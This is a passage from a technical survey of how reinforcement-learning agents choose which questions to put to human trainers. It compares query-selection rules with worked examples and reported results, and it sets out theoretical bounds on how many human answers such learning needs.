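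People also make mistakes. Yang and colleagues took answers from weaker policies in two locomotion tasks and found that OAP still improved performance more than online fine-tuning did, even when the policy giving the answers scored below 50. This is encouraging, but unlike a weak policy, which makes the same mistakes every time, a person may answer the same question differently on different days.

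CQ2L has no equivalent of $C$ in Advise and treats every answer as certain. If a person were right 80% of the time, about 18,000 of 90,000 answers would favour the worse action. Some of these would waste a query by leaving the recorded action in place, but others would replace it with a worse one. The filter limits the damage by keeping the replacements near the data. A version for people would need to weight each answer by its reliability, and probably to ask about far fewer states.

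## Choosing which actions to ask about

OAP and CQ2L learned from around 100,000 answers, too many for a person to give, though a trained program can supply them. With only a few hundred answers, or only ten, the learner has to choose which actions to ask about. Methods for choosing are called active learning. The simplest alternative is to ask at random, which is surprisingly hard to beat.

Most of the methods use one of five rules, or a mixture of them:

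| Rule | Ask where or when |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the best action | $-\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a$ is high, where $p_a$ is the probability that action $a$ is the best one in state $s$ |
| Disagreement between models | $\mathrm{Var}_i\big[Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,b)\big]$ is high, where $Q_1, Q_2, \dots$ are separately trained models |
| Expected gain from an answer | $\mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[Q(s,a) \mid \text{answer}]\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[Q(s,a)]$ is high |
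| Closeness to the current policy | $d^\pi(s)$ is high, where $d^\pi(s)$ is the share of its time that the agent now spends in $s$ |
| Stalled progress | A measure of performance $J$ has dropped by more than $\epsilon$, or has not improved for $P$ steps |

The sum in the first row is the entropy, measured in bits. It is 0 when the learner is certain and 1 when two actions are equally likely to be best.

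### Uncertain states and useful answers

Suppose the learner can ask about one of two states. In state X, two actions differ in value by 0.1, and each is equally likely to be better. In state Y, the first action is better by 2 with probability 0.9 and worse by 2 otherwise.

Without an answer, the agent picks the wrong action in X half the time and loses 0.1 when it does, so a perfect answer is worth $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$. In Y, the agent takes the first action and loses 2 with probability 0.1, so a perfect answer is worth $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. The entropy over which action is best is 1 bit in X but only 0.47 bits in Y, so a learner that asks where entropy is highest asks about X and gets a quarter of the benefit of asking about Y.

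Disagreement between models does better here because it depends on the size of the gap. It fails in a different way in a third state, Z, where the first action is certainly better, but by either 1 or 9.

| State | Entropy | Standard deviation of the gap | Worth of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 bit | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Y | 0.47 bits | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Z | 0 bits | 4 | 0 |

The models disagree most about Z, where no answer could change what the agent does.

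These figures are for one visit to each state and assume that the person is never wrong. If the agent passes through X more than four times as often as through Y, asking in X is worth more. If the person is right 80% of the time, one answer in X is worth 0.03. One answer in Y is worth nothing, because even an answer against the first action only cuts its odds from 9:1 to 9:4, and the agent still takes it. Two such answers would bring the odds to 9:16 and change the choice, so asking twice in Y is worth 0.056, compared with 0.03 for asking twice in X. A rule based only on the value of the next answer would therefore choose X, even when the agent can ask twice.

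### A crowd of trainers, some of them unreliable

Erskine and colleagues tested the entropy rule together with a way to learn from several trainers at once. Their method builds on Advise, which needs to know how often a trainer is right. They estimate this for each trainer in three steps:

1. Start with the agent's own policy as the probability that each action is the best one.
2. Count how many of each trainer's labels agree with these probabilities. A "right" for an action that is 70% likely to be best counts as 0.7 of a correct label and 0.3 of a wrong one.
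3. Recalculate the probabilities, giving more weight to trainers with better records, and return to step 2 until the numbers settle.

Every trainer starts with an imaginary record of 90 correct labels and 10 wrong ones, so the estimated reliability is

$$\hat C = \frac{\text{correct} + 90}{\text{correct} + \text{wrong} + 100}.$$

The method therefore treats a trainer who is right only 30% of the time as reliable for a while. Even if the learner already knew the best actions, the estimate of the trainer's accuracy would not fall to 50% until the trainer had given 200 labels. Once the estimate is below 50%, the method reverses the trainer's labels, taking "right" as evidence against an action, so a consistently bad trainer becomes useful.

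In a small version of Pac-Man, agents that assumed their trainers were 80% reliable did poorly when the true figure was 60%, 40% or 20%. Agents that estimated the reliability did well at every level, although assuming 80% worked best when that figure was correct. The trainers were simulated, however, and made their mistakes at random. If most people in a real crowd shared a misconception, the procedure could rate the few who were right as unreliable.

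To choose questions, the method first estimates how likely each action is to be the best. It treats each Q-value as a bell curve that narrows with the square root of the number of visits, calculates the probability that each action's value is the highest, and combines this with the trainers' labels. Choosing the question with the highest ordinary entropy can then favour actions about which there is already some information, because each question asks only whether one action is the best. With four actions and no information, each has a probability of 0.25, and the entropy of a yes-or-no question with that probability is 0.81 bits. If information raises an action's probability to 0.5, the entropy rises to 1 bit.

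The one-versus-all entropy corrects this by comparing the action with the average of its rivals. With $N$ actions, it rescales the probability $p$ to

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/(N-1)}$$

and takes the yes-or-no entropy of $p'$. For four actions, 0.25 becomes 0.5 and scores 1 bit, while 0.5 becomes 0.75 and scores 0.81. After each episode, the learner asks about the actions in it that scored highest.

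In the games, four simulated trainers were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. The glucose task used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of some preclinical trials of insulin treatments. In this task, the agent had five trainers and chose among six insulin doses for three virtual patients. The game scores below are areas under the learning curve, so faster learning gives a higher score. The glucose figures are the share of time that blood glucose was in the healthy range over all of training.

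| Task | No feedback | Random questions | Highest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 546.9 | 632.0 | 660.8 |
| Taxi | 201.3 | 209.2 | 209.8 |
| Frozen Lake, open map | 0.0 | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| Frozen Lake, easy | 0.2 | 38.3 | 38.6 |
| Frozen Lake, medium | 0.0 | 31.4 | 35.1 |
| Frozen Lake, maze | 0.0 | 19.1 | 26.4 |
| Glucose, child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Glucose, adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
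| Glucose, adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the benefit came from asking for judgements, however the actions were chosen. In Pac-Man, asking about random actions produced three quarters of the improvement. Choosing actions by entropy raised the score 38% above random choice in the Frozen Lake maze, where the agent has to pass through narrow gaps between holes in the ice, but it added almost nothing in Taxi or on the easy map.

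Erskine and colleagues think the difference comes from how many good routes a task has. Taxi has many, so several actions in a state may be equally good, as in state X, and uncertainty about which is best does no harm. They also suspect that some of the high entropy in Taxi occurred early in training and reflected only a lack of data. The explanation is plausible, but the open Frozen Lake map also had many routes, and using entropy helped slightly more there than on the easy map.

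The feedback budgets were large. In the glucose task, trainers gave feedback 10% of the time over 2,000 episodes of up to 480 steps, which is as many as 96,000 labels per trainer. The method also stores a separate value for every state and action, so it doesn't yet extend to camera images or continuous movements.

### Asking only when the answer is worth the interruption

The expected-gain rule would choose Y over X directly. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) applies this rule to a robot that can ask a person a question in the middle of a task. The robot has already learned a Q-function, $Q(s,a;\omega)$, for each version $\omega$ of what the person might want. It keeps a probability that each version is correct and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every answer.

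At each step, the robot considers pairs of actions and calculates the value of asking about each pair:

$$\mathrm{EVOI} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}_{\omega \mid \text{answer}}\,Q(s,a;\omega)\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\,Q(s,a;\omega)$$

It asks the best question only if this exceeds a threshold $c$, and otherwise acts on its current beliefs. The designer sets $c$ by trial to get an acceptable number of questions. (The formula printed in the paper takes the maximum inside the expectation over $\omega$, which would make every question worth exactly 0. The version here follows the paper's verbal description.)

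The calculation accounts for human error by assuming that people choose the better action with probability $\sigma(\beta \times \text{gap})$, where a larger $\beta$ means a more accurate person. At $\beta = 2$, a person is right 55% of the time in X and 98% in Y, so one answer is worth 0.005 in X and 0.16 in Y. At $\beta = 1$, accuracy in Y falls to 88%, so a single answer is worth nothing there because it can't change the choice of a robot that is already 90% confident.

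Two approximations keep the calculation manageable. The robot assumes it will ask no further questions, which makes it underestimate how well it will do later. It also averages Q-functions that are each calculated as if, from the next step on, the robot knew what the person wanted, which has the opposite effect. Myers and colleagues argue that the errors partly cancel, because the robot will usually ask again when the possible goals call for different actions.

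They tested the rule on 22 people, who answered questions from a simulated car on a crowded motorway. For example, when the car was stuck behind a slow vehicle, it might ask whether to slow down or overtake on the right. They compared the rule with two alternatives. With one, the car asked at random, and with the other, it asked whenever the variance of the best action's Q-value was high. In both alternatives, the question offered the two actions with the highest expected values.

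| Average result | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeats of the previous question | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Deviation from the preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| "Asked at the important decision points", from 1 to 7 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

With the uncertainty rule, the agent mostly repeated questions. If an answer leaves the variance above the threshold, the agent asks again, whether or not another answer could help. It kept to people's preferred speed less well with this rule than with random questions. People rated the value-of-information rule significantly higher than random questions on all five survey items. Against the uncertainty rule, the difference was significant only for the item in the table.

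The method depends on a lot of earlier training, since someone has to define the possible tasks and their rewards before the robot interacts with a person. It also needs people to answer immediately, which is unrealistic in city traffic. People can easily choose between "slow down" and "overtake", but they would find it harder to compare two settings of a robot arm's joints, so Myers and colleagues suggest showing them a simulation of both.

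### Questions that separate good policies

Calculating the gain from every possible answer takes a lot of computation in a large problem. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) instead look for questions that distinguish between policies that could still be the best.

In their example, a robot collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. It has only four moves, and two routes are worth considering. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, but one picks up the apple and the other the corn. Choosing between the routes therefore takes only two questions, one about the apple and one about the corn. Learning an accurate reward function would require asking about all four foods.

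The method, IDRL, first needs a set of candidate policies. It draws several reward functions at random from its current beliefs and finds a good policy for each. It then chooses the question in two steps:

$$\pi_1, \pi_2 = \arg\max_{\pi,\pi'} H\big(G(\pi) - G(\pi')\big), \qquad q = \arg\max_q I\big(G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2);\ \text{answer to } q\big)$$

$G(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$. $H$ is the entropy of the difference in return between two policies, so it takes account of how much is at stake. $I$ is how much the answer is expected to reduce that entropy. If the beliefs are Gaussian, the learner finds the two policies whose difference in return has the highest variance, then picks the question that reduces this variance most. Between X and Y, it asks about Y. It ignores Z because every reward function it draws leads to the same choice there.

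The answers in the experiments came from the true reward function. In two tasks, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and the learner could ask for ratings of 20 clips. The table gives the return lost compared with a policy trained on the true reward.

| Choice of questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
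| IDRL, candidates chosen once | 7.6 | 12 |
| IDRL, candidates updated for every question | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Choosing questions to gain information about the reward function did worse than choosing them at random. The questions were spread over the whole corridor, including parts the robot couldn't yet reach. IDRL's questions began near the starting point and moved farther along as the robot improved, but it took about 40 hours of computing time instead of 2 or 3.

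A version with neural networks learned from 1,400 comparisons of clips on eight standard movement tasks. On average it did better than asking random questions, but it did worse on a few tasks, including one with a running robot called HalfCheetah. Lindner and colleagues suspect that much of this variation comes from which clips were available to ask about. They also warn that a reward function learned this way may not carry over to a new environment. For example, if a fifth move later lets the robot reach the pear, it won't have learned whether the person likes pears.

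### Questions the agent has outgrown

Many methods store everything the agent has done and pick clips from all of it. They often choose the clips on which reward models disagree most, but several researchers had noticed that this was hardly better than picking at random. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They had an agent learn to cross an open square to a goal and recorded which clips each selection rule chose. The clips that caused the most disagreement tended to come from places the current policy no longer visited. Human judgements of these clips improved the reward model in those places but did not help the agent's next attempt.

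Their remedy, which takes a few lines of code, is to pick clips at random from only the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. The learner also draws half of the steps for its Bellman updates from those trajectories, so that the Q-function becomes more accurate for the kind of behaviour the person has just judged. On six movement tasks and three manipulation tasks with a scripted teacher, the full method, QPA, outperformed PEBBLE and SURF, two established methods that selected clips by disagreement, with the same number of answers.

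QPA also cuts each labelled pair of clips into many shorter pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of questions. However, adding only the restriction to recent clips improved PEBBLE. When Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of the clips from the whole collection, hoping to find better behaviour, performance fell. CQ2L's filter also keeps its questions close to familiar behaviour, but that behaviour comes from a fixed dataset, and the filter is meant to protect the Q-function from errors.

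If the agent has settled into a mediocre routine, staying close to the current policy means that all the questions will be about that routine. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for clips whose predicted reward is both high and uncertain. It searches the agent's entire history, which Hu and colleagues advise against, but the preference for high predicted reward steers the questions towards behaviour that a good policy might show.

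On ten simulated manipulation tasks, switching off this selection rule reduced the average success rate over training from 76% to 69%. On one task, Door Open, selecting by entropy led to a success rate of 0.1%. UBP2 also sends the agent to explore uncertain places, so its history contains more good behaviour to ask about than the history of an agent that mostly repeats itself. This may be why searching the whole history worked here. In both studies, the worst questions were about behaviour that neither the current policy nor a good one would produce.

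### Ten questions about a fixed dataset

When the learner only has a dataset, there is no recent behaviour to stay close to. OPRIDE, which Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, designed for this case, trains several reward models on the answers so far and a value function for each. It then asks about the two clips $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ for which some pair of value functions, $V_i$ and $V_j$, disagrees most about the difference:

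$$\Big|\big(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)\big) - \big(V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2)\big)\Big|$$

Suppose one value function gives two clips values of 10 and 4, and another gives them 15 and 9. The values for each clip differ by 5, but both functions rate the first clip 6 higher than the second, so the expression is 0 and asking a person to compare the clips would not help distinguish the functions. If the second function instead gives 5 and 9, the expression is 10. The functions now rank the clips in opposite orders, so a comparison can show which ranking is right.

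Using values instead of rewards matters for the same reason as in the food example. Yang and colleagues describe two actions that lead to a dead end and have very uncertain immediate rewards, and two others that lead somewhere good and have known rewards of 0. Reward models disagree most about the dead-end actions, so a learner that chose questions by that disagreement would ask a person to compare those two, even though no sensible agent would take either.

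Each method was limited to ten questions per task about 50-step clips, and the answers were simulated. OPRL selects questions based on disagreement between reward models. Preference Transformer is the elaborate reward learner mentioned earlier.

| Average score | OPRL | Preference Transformer | IDRL | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 manipulation tasks | 30.4 | 31.4 | 57.0 | 65.3 |
| 6 mazes | 27.1 | 50.4 | 52.8 | 56.8 |

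OPRIDE also lowers the discount factor wherever its Q-functions disagree, so that the agent relies less on overestimated values, and this accounts for part of its lead. A separate test kept this discounting and changed only how the questions were chosen. Over seven manipulation tasks, the average score was 58 with random questions, 57 with questions chosen by disagreement between reward models, and 83 with OPRIDE's rule. Most of the difference came from two tasks. On one of them, inserting a peg from the side, the scores were 14, 10 and 79, in the same order.

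OPRIDE scored lower than OPRL at pulling a lever (52 to 63) and lower than IDRL at basketball (61 to 83). With only ten questions, one rule for choosing them can easily miss something that another finds by luck.

Yang and colleagues also recruited 15 people with gaming experience, who each compared 50 pairs of clips from each of five Atari games. That made 750 comparisons per game, far more than ten. OPRIDE scored highest in every game, for example 257 in Breakout against 154 for IDRL. The people answered questions that OPRIDE had selected, so it isn't clear which answers the competing methods learned from.

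### Waiting until progress stalls

All these rules depend on the learner's own estimates, so they can miss mistakes the learner is confident about. An agent that is certain it should go left from A has an entropy of 0, so it will bump into the wall without asking. Its lack of progress is easy to see, however, and the Q-OIL study found that people also tend to step in when progress is poor.

*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) introduces SPARQ, a rule for when the agent should ask for help. The agent tracks a measure of progress, such as the average return or the distance to the goal. It asks when the measure gets worse by more than $\epsilon$ or hasn't improved for $P$ steps, provided that some budget is left and enough time has passed since the last question. The teacher then supplies the action.

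Muraleedharan and Anamika J H suggest setting $P$ to between one and two typical episode lengths. They set $\epsilon$ to the 5th to 10th percentile of the drop sizes seen early in training. The waiting time between questions can then be adjusted until the rate of questions matches the budget.

They tried it on a simulated robot arm that learned to pick up a cube in 50,000 steps, with a program as the teacher.

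| Rule | Final success | Share of the budget used | Questions per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 61% | 0% | 0 |
| Always ask | 100% | 26.6% | 1.33 |
| Ask at random | 100% | 12.6% | 0.63 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% | 0.66 |

SPARQ asked half as many questions as an agent that always asks, but asking at random worked just as well with slightly fewer. The researchers attribute this to the simple task, in which the agent sees only the cube's position, so a question at almost any moment helps. They report that SPARQ learned faster and more steadily than random asking and spread its questions more evenly, which may be easier for the person answering. Results from one simple task can't show whether the rule would help in a harder one.

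The rule also determines only when to ask. The agent may have made the decisive mistake many steps before it detects that it is stuck. A designer could use the stall to trigger a question and another rule to choose which action from the last few dozen steps to ask about.

### A procedure for spending the budget

1. Start with random questions about the agent's recent behaviour, using perhaps a fifth of the budget. Uncertainty estimates from a handful of answers mostly reflect the lack of data. With a budget of ten there is no room for this, and one or two random questions will have to do.

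2. Choose a rule that suits the task:

| Situation | Rule |
|---|---|
| The task has many good solutions | Keep asking at random about recent behaviour |
| One wrong action at a narrow point ruins the attempt | One-versus-all entropy, limited to recent behaviour |
| The agent has Q-functions for a known set of possible goals, and a person can answer at once | Expected gain, with a threshold |
| The learner can practise cheaply, but answers are very expensive | IDRL |
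| There is a fixed dataset and time for only a few questions | Disagreement between value functions |
| The agent is confident but not improving | Stalled progress |

3. If several people answer, estimate how reliable each one is, whichever rule selects the questions. Ask everyone a few questions with known answers first, because the crowd method starts by trusting everybody.

4. Keep about one question in five random throughout, and record for every answer whether it changed the action the agent would take. An answer that changes nothing now may still count later, as in state Y, but if this goes on for dozens of questions, the rule is wasting them. If the random questions change the agent's choices more often than the selected ones, in states that it actually visits, go back to random. With 50 questions of each kind, a difference such as 40% against 20% is unlikely to be chance.

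5. When training is cheap, make a more direct test. Train one copy of the agent on the random answers and another on an equal number of selected ones, repeat this with several random seeds, and compare the returns. Don't compare how well the two copies predict people's answers to the selected questions, because the rule picked those for being hard or unusual. IDRL found better policies without always having a more accurate reward model, so even predictions on random questions can point the wrong way.

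6. Read through the questions from time to time. The same question several times in a row suggests that the rule is reacting to uncertainty that answers can't remove. Questions about places the agent left long ago call for a limit on how old a clip may be. If people often can't tell the two actions apart, the rule is probably sending them to states like X.

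## Working out how many answers are needed

A good selection rule gets more out of each answer, but the designer still has to decide how many answers to pay for. Theorists approach this by proving query bounds, which are formulas for a number of answers that is always enough. A typical bound guarantees that a learner with $N$ answers will, with probability at least $1-\delta$, find a policy $\hat\pi$ with

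$$V^{\hat\pi} \geq V^* - \epsilon,$$

where both values are expected returns from the start of the task. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, an agent that starts in cell A of the corridor would learn a policy worth at least 5.7, out of a possible 6.2, in at least 95% of training runs.

The guarantee covers every task that meets the theorem's assumptions, including the hardest one, but it holds only if people answer exactly as the feedback model describes. Most bounds use the symbol $\tilde O$ to show that they omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they give the growth in the number of answers but not the number itself. Some theorists also prove lower bounds, which give a minimum number of answers that any algorithm needs on the hardest tasks.

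### What a large gap costs

In the logistic model of comparisons, one answer gives an amount of information about the gap $x$ between two options equal to the slope of the curve, $\sigma'(x)$. The number of answers needed to measure the gap is proportional to the reciprocal,

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(x)} = 2 + e^x + e^{-x} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the probability that a person picks the better option. The last column of the table gives the number of repeated answers that would measure the gap with a standard error of 0.5.

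| Gap | Chance of picking the better option | $1/\sigma'(x)$ | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 16 |
| 1.62 (cell A) | 83.5% | 7.3 | 29 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 57 | 226 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 88,000 |

At a gap of 10, practically every answer is the same, and a gap of 12 would produce the same data. A single answer is almost certain to identify the better option. But the learners in these theorems also combine the sizes of the gaps to predict comparisons that nobody has made.

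This is why comparing actions can require fewer answers than comparing whole trajectories. If each of 20 steps can give a reward of up to 0.5, the total rewards of two trajectories can differ by 10. Two actions in the same state differ only by the reward lost through one mistake, and an agent can often recover from a mistake. If the worst mistake loses a reward of 1, the factor is 5.1 instead of 22,000. The bounds below contain the square of this factor, which is about 19 million times larger for trajectories than for actions.

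### REGIME: explore first, ask once

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound for trajectory comparisons with an algorithm called REGIME. They assume that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $r_h(s,a) = \phi_h(s,a)\cdot\theta_h$, and that only the weights $\theta_h$ are unknown. The algorithm has six steps:

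1. The agent explores without any feedback and learns a model of how its actions change the state.
2. The software uses this model to predict the total features $\hat\phi(\pi)$ that each policy would collect. It picks the two policies with the largest $\|\hat\phi(\pi_0) - \hat\phi(\pi_1)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, adds their difference to the record $\Sigma$ of what earlier pairs cover, and repeats this $N$ times.
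3. The agent runs both policies of every pair once.
4. People say which trajectory in each pair they prefer.
5. The learner fits the weights by maximum likelihood.
6. The agent adopts the policy with the highest predicted return.

The second step spreads the questions over the feature space. Suppose there are two features and $\Sigma$ starts as the identity matrix. A pair of policies that differ by 3 in the first feature scores 3, and a pair that differ by 1 in the second feature scores 1, so the software picks the first pair. The entry of $\Sigma$ for the first feature then rises from 1 to 10. The first pair now scores $3/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.95$, so the software picks the second pair next.

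Nobody has to wait for the agent to learn between questions, and many people can answer at the same time. The designer can also reuse the trajectories for other tasks in the same environment, because the agent collected them without knowing the reward.

Zhan and colleagues prove that REGIME succeeds with

$$N = \tilde O\left(\frac{d^2 H^5 R^4 B^2 \kappa^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

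answers. Here $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $R$ limits the length of the feature vectors and $B$ that of the weight vectors. The constant $\kappa$ is the value of $1/\sigma'$ at the highest possible return of a trajectory, $r_{\max}$. (The paper prints the exponents in $\kappa$ as $2r_{\max}$, but its own definition gives $r_{\max}$.) One of the five factors of $H$ comes from the starting value of $\Sigma$, for which the smallest permitted choice is $4HR^2$ times the identity matrix.

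REGIME's bound on the number of answers does not depend on the number of states. An earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues required a human judgement on every pair of trajectories it collected, so its bound has an extra term that grows with the square of the number of states. REGIME still needs that many trajectories to learn how the environment works, but people don't have to judge them.

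### The version for actions

REGIME-action asks people to compare two actions in the same state. For each time step $h$, the software chooses $N$ pairs of policies that would act differently at that step, again so as to cover the feature space. The agent follows the first policy until step $h$, and the software draws one action from each policy in the state it has reached. After people have compared the actions, the learner fits the optimal advantages, and the agent takes the action with the highest fitted advantage in every state. The bound is

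$$N = \tilde O\left(\frac{d^2 H^2 R^4 B^2 \kappa_{\text{adv}}^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $\kappa_{\text{adv}}$ is the value of $1/\sigma'$ at the largest possible cost of one mistake. The algorithm collects $N$ answers at every time step, which makes $H \times N$ in total. The total therefore grows with $H^3$, compared with $H^5$ for trajectories. The largest cost of a mistake is also never more than $r_{\max}$, and is often far less.

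The corridor example shows how loose such a bound can be. With one feature for each of the six combinations of cell and move, episodes of four steps and $\epsilon = 1$, the formula gives about 145 million answers over all four steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. This calculation uses the corridor's advantages unchanged, although the corridor doesn't fit the theorem exactly because it has a discount factor instead of a fixed episode length and its rewards are not between 0 and 1.

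With 15 answers, nine in A and three each in B and C, a designer who took a majority vote would find the optimal policy about 98.7% of the time if people follow the logistic model. The bound is much larger because it has to cover every task with the same $d$, $H$ and $\kappa_{\text{adv}}$, and because the proof makes worst-case assumptions at several points. Squaring $\kappa_{\text{adv}}$ seems to be one of these, since the number of answers needed to measure a single gap grows only linearly with $\kappa_{\text{adv}}$.

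### What the action bound assumes

The designer has to know features in which the optimal advantages are linear, and these are harder to find than features for the rewards. In the corridor, two features are enough to describe every reward, because each move gives a reward of −1 and entering the goal adds 11. The optimal advantages of moving left, −1.62, −3.42 and −3.8, depend on everything that can happen afterwards. A designer who could write down a few good features for them would already know much of the solution. Giving every state and action its own feature always works, but $d$ then grows with the number of states, and the bound grows with $d^2$.

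The theorem also assumes that people judge actions by $Q^*$, which the earlier experiments with ratings suggest may not be true. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, instead assume that people prefer the action that would turn out better if they themselves took over afterwards. Their guarantee is weaker because it compares the agent with the person rather than with the best possible policy.

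The agent can still do better than the person. Imagine someone who goes right in B and C but habitually goes left in A, so they bump into the wall forever and get a return of −10. If asked to compare the moves in A, they would prefer right, because it leads to B, and they know the way from there. An agent that followed their judgement would earn 6.2.

REGIME is also hard to compute, because both versions search over all pairs of policies and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, call this approach computationally infeasible. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also design a batch of questions in advance, but they explore by adding randomness, which needs only ordinary reinforcement learning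 as a subroutine. Their guarantees cover both the final policy and the losses during learning. In their experiments, the method was competitive with learning from the reward itself and used few queries.

### When the data already exist

If the agent can't explore, the bound also depends on what the dataset contains. In Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithm for this case, FREEHAND-action, fits the optimal advantages to recorded comparisons of actions and then takes the highest-scoring action in each state. Its expected loss is at most proportional to

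$$H|\mathcal A|\left(\frac{\kappa_A^2\, C_{\text{act}}}{N}\right)^{\beta/(\beta+2)},$$

apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the margin between actions. $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $\kappa_A$ plays the same role as $\kappa_{\text{adv}}$.

The exponent depends on how common near-ties are. Zhan and colleagues assume that, under the best policy, the chance of meeting an inferior action within $\alpha$ of the best one is at most $(\alpha/\alpha_0)^\beta$. A large $\beta$ means near-ties are rare.

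| $\beta$ | Answers grow with | Effect of halving $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1/\epsilon^3$ | 8 times as many |
| 2 | $1/\epsilon^2$ | 4 times as many |
| Infinite (no near-ties) | $1/\epsilon$ | Twice as many |

The corridor belongs in the last row, because no wrong move there costs less than 1.62.

The coverage term $C_{\text{act}}$ measures how well the dataset represents the states that the best policy visits. If the best policy spends 20% of its time in a state that makes up 1% of the data, the term can reach 20, or more if the recorded comparisons also leave out relevant actions. The dataset can omit states that the best policy never visits.

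Coverage can be a much bigger problem for trajectories than for single steps. If the best policy's action is half as common in the data as it should be at each of 20 independent steps, its whole trajectory is about a million times too rare. Zhan and colleagues constructed tasks in which the data covered each step well, but no learner could guarantee a good policy from trajectory comparisons, however many it had. However, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves a bound for trajectory comparisons that depends only on coverage of single steps. Both results are proven, so they must rest on different assumptions, and the extra difficulty with trajectories is not inevitable.

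### Good-or-bad labels and a fixed number of questions

In the bounds so far, greater accuracy always requires more answers. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, found conditions under which it doesn't. The agent first explores without feedback. The software then selects some of the recorded state–action pairs, and a person labels each one good or bad. The number of labels is at most

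$$\tilde O\left(\frac{H \dim^2}{\Delta^2}\right),$$

where $\dim$ measures the complexity of the functions that might describe the person's answers. For a weighted sum of $d$ features it is at most proportional to $d$. Neither $\epsilon$ nor the complexity of the environment appears in the formula.

This is possible because the true reward is always 0 or 1, and the person gives the right label with probability greater than $\tfrac12 + \Delta$. Once the learner has estimated the probability that the label is 1 to within $\Delta$, it can tell whether that probability is above or below one half. This determines the reward exactly, so more labels would not help. The remaining error comes from the agent's limited knowledge of the environment. The agent can reduce this error by exploring more, and the number of episodes needed grows with $1/\epsilon^2$.

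For each question, the software compares all the functions that nearly agree on the pairs already selected and picks the pair on which two of them differ most. This calculation doesn't use the answers, so the person can receive all the questions in one batch.

The noise assumption applies to every pair of state and action. If people label every pair correctly at least 80% of the time, $\Delta = 0.3$ and $1/\Delta^2$ is about 11. If the minimum is 60%, $1/\Delta^2$ is 100. A single pair that people label correctly only 51% of the time raises it to 10,000, even if all the other pairs are easy to label. Kong and Yang also assume that the learner's family of functions includes the true one, and that the environment either is small enough for a table or has a particular linear structure.

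The labels have to describe immediate rewards, as when someone judges whether a robot has completed a backflip. If a trainer instead labels every correct move as good, the agent can fall into the loops described earlier, no matter how many labels it gets.

Kong and Yang tested the method in a small simulated environment. It needed about 70 labels to get within 0.02 of the best policy when it chose the questions, and about 200 when it didn't. With $\Delta = 0.05$, it got within 0.01 of the best policy after about 150 labels and 2,000 steps in the environment.

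### Asking an expert what to do

An expert who names the right action gives more information than one who compares two options. *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (Amortila, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Delphi algorithm, which uses the actions an expert names to test guesses about the value function. Delphi requires the expert's value function to be a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the state, but it doesn't require similar structure in the $Q$-values or the environment's dynamics.

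The learner starts with the most optimistic weights that fit all the expert's answers so far. The agent then acts on this guess, choosing in each state an action whose reward and next state agree with the guessed values under the Bellman equation. If the agent can always find such an action, the guessed values correctly predict the return of the agent's policy, and because the guess was optimistic, this policy is at least about as good as the expert's. If the agent reaches a state where no action agrees, it asks the expert what to do there, and the answer rules out the guess.

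Each answer also adds a linear equation that the right weights must satisfy, and the new equation never follows from the old ones. There can be at most $d+1$ such equations, so with exact measurements the learner asks at most $d+1$ questions. In practice, it has to estimate the average outcome of each action by trying it repeatedly, so it must be able to return to the previous state. It then needs $O(d \ln(B/\epsilon))$ questions, a number that does not depend on the length of the task. Amortila and colleagues estimate that existing imitation methods would need on the order of $dH^4/\epsilon^2$.

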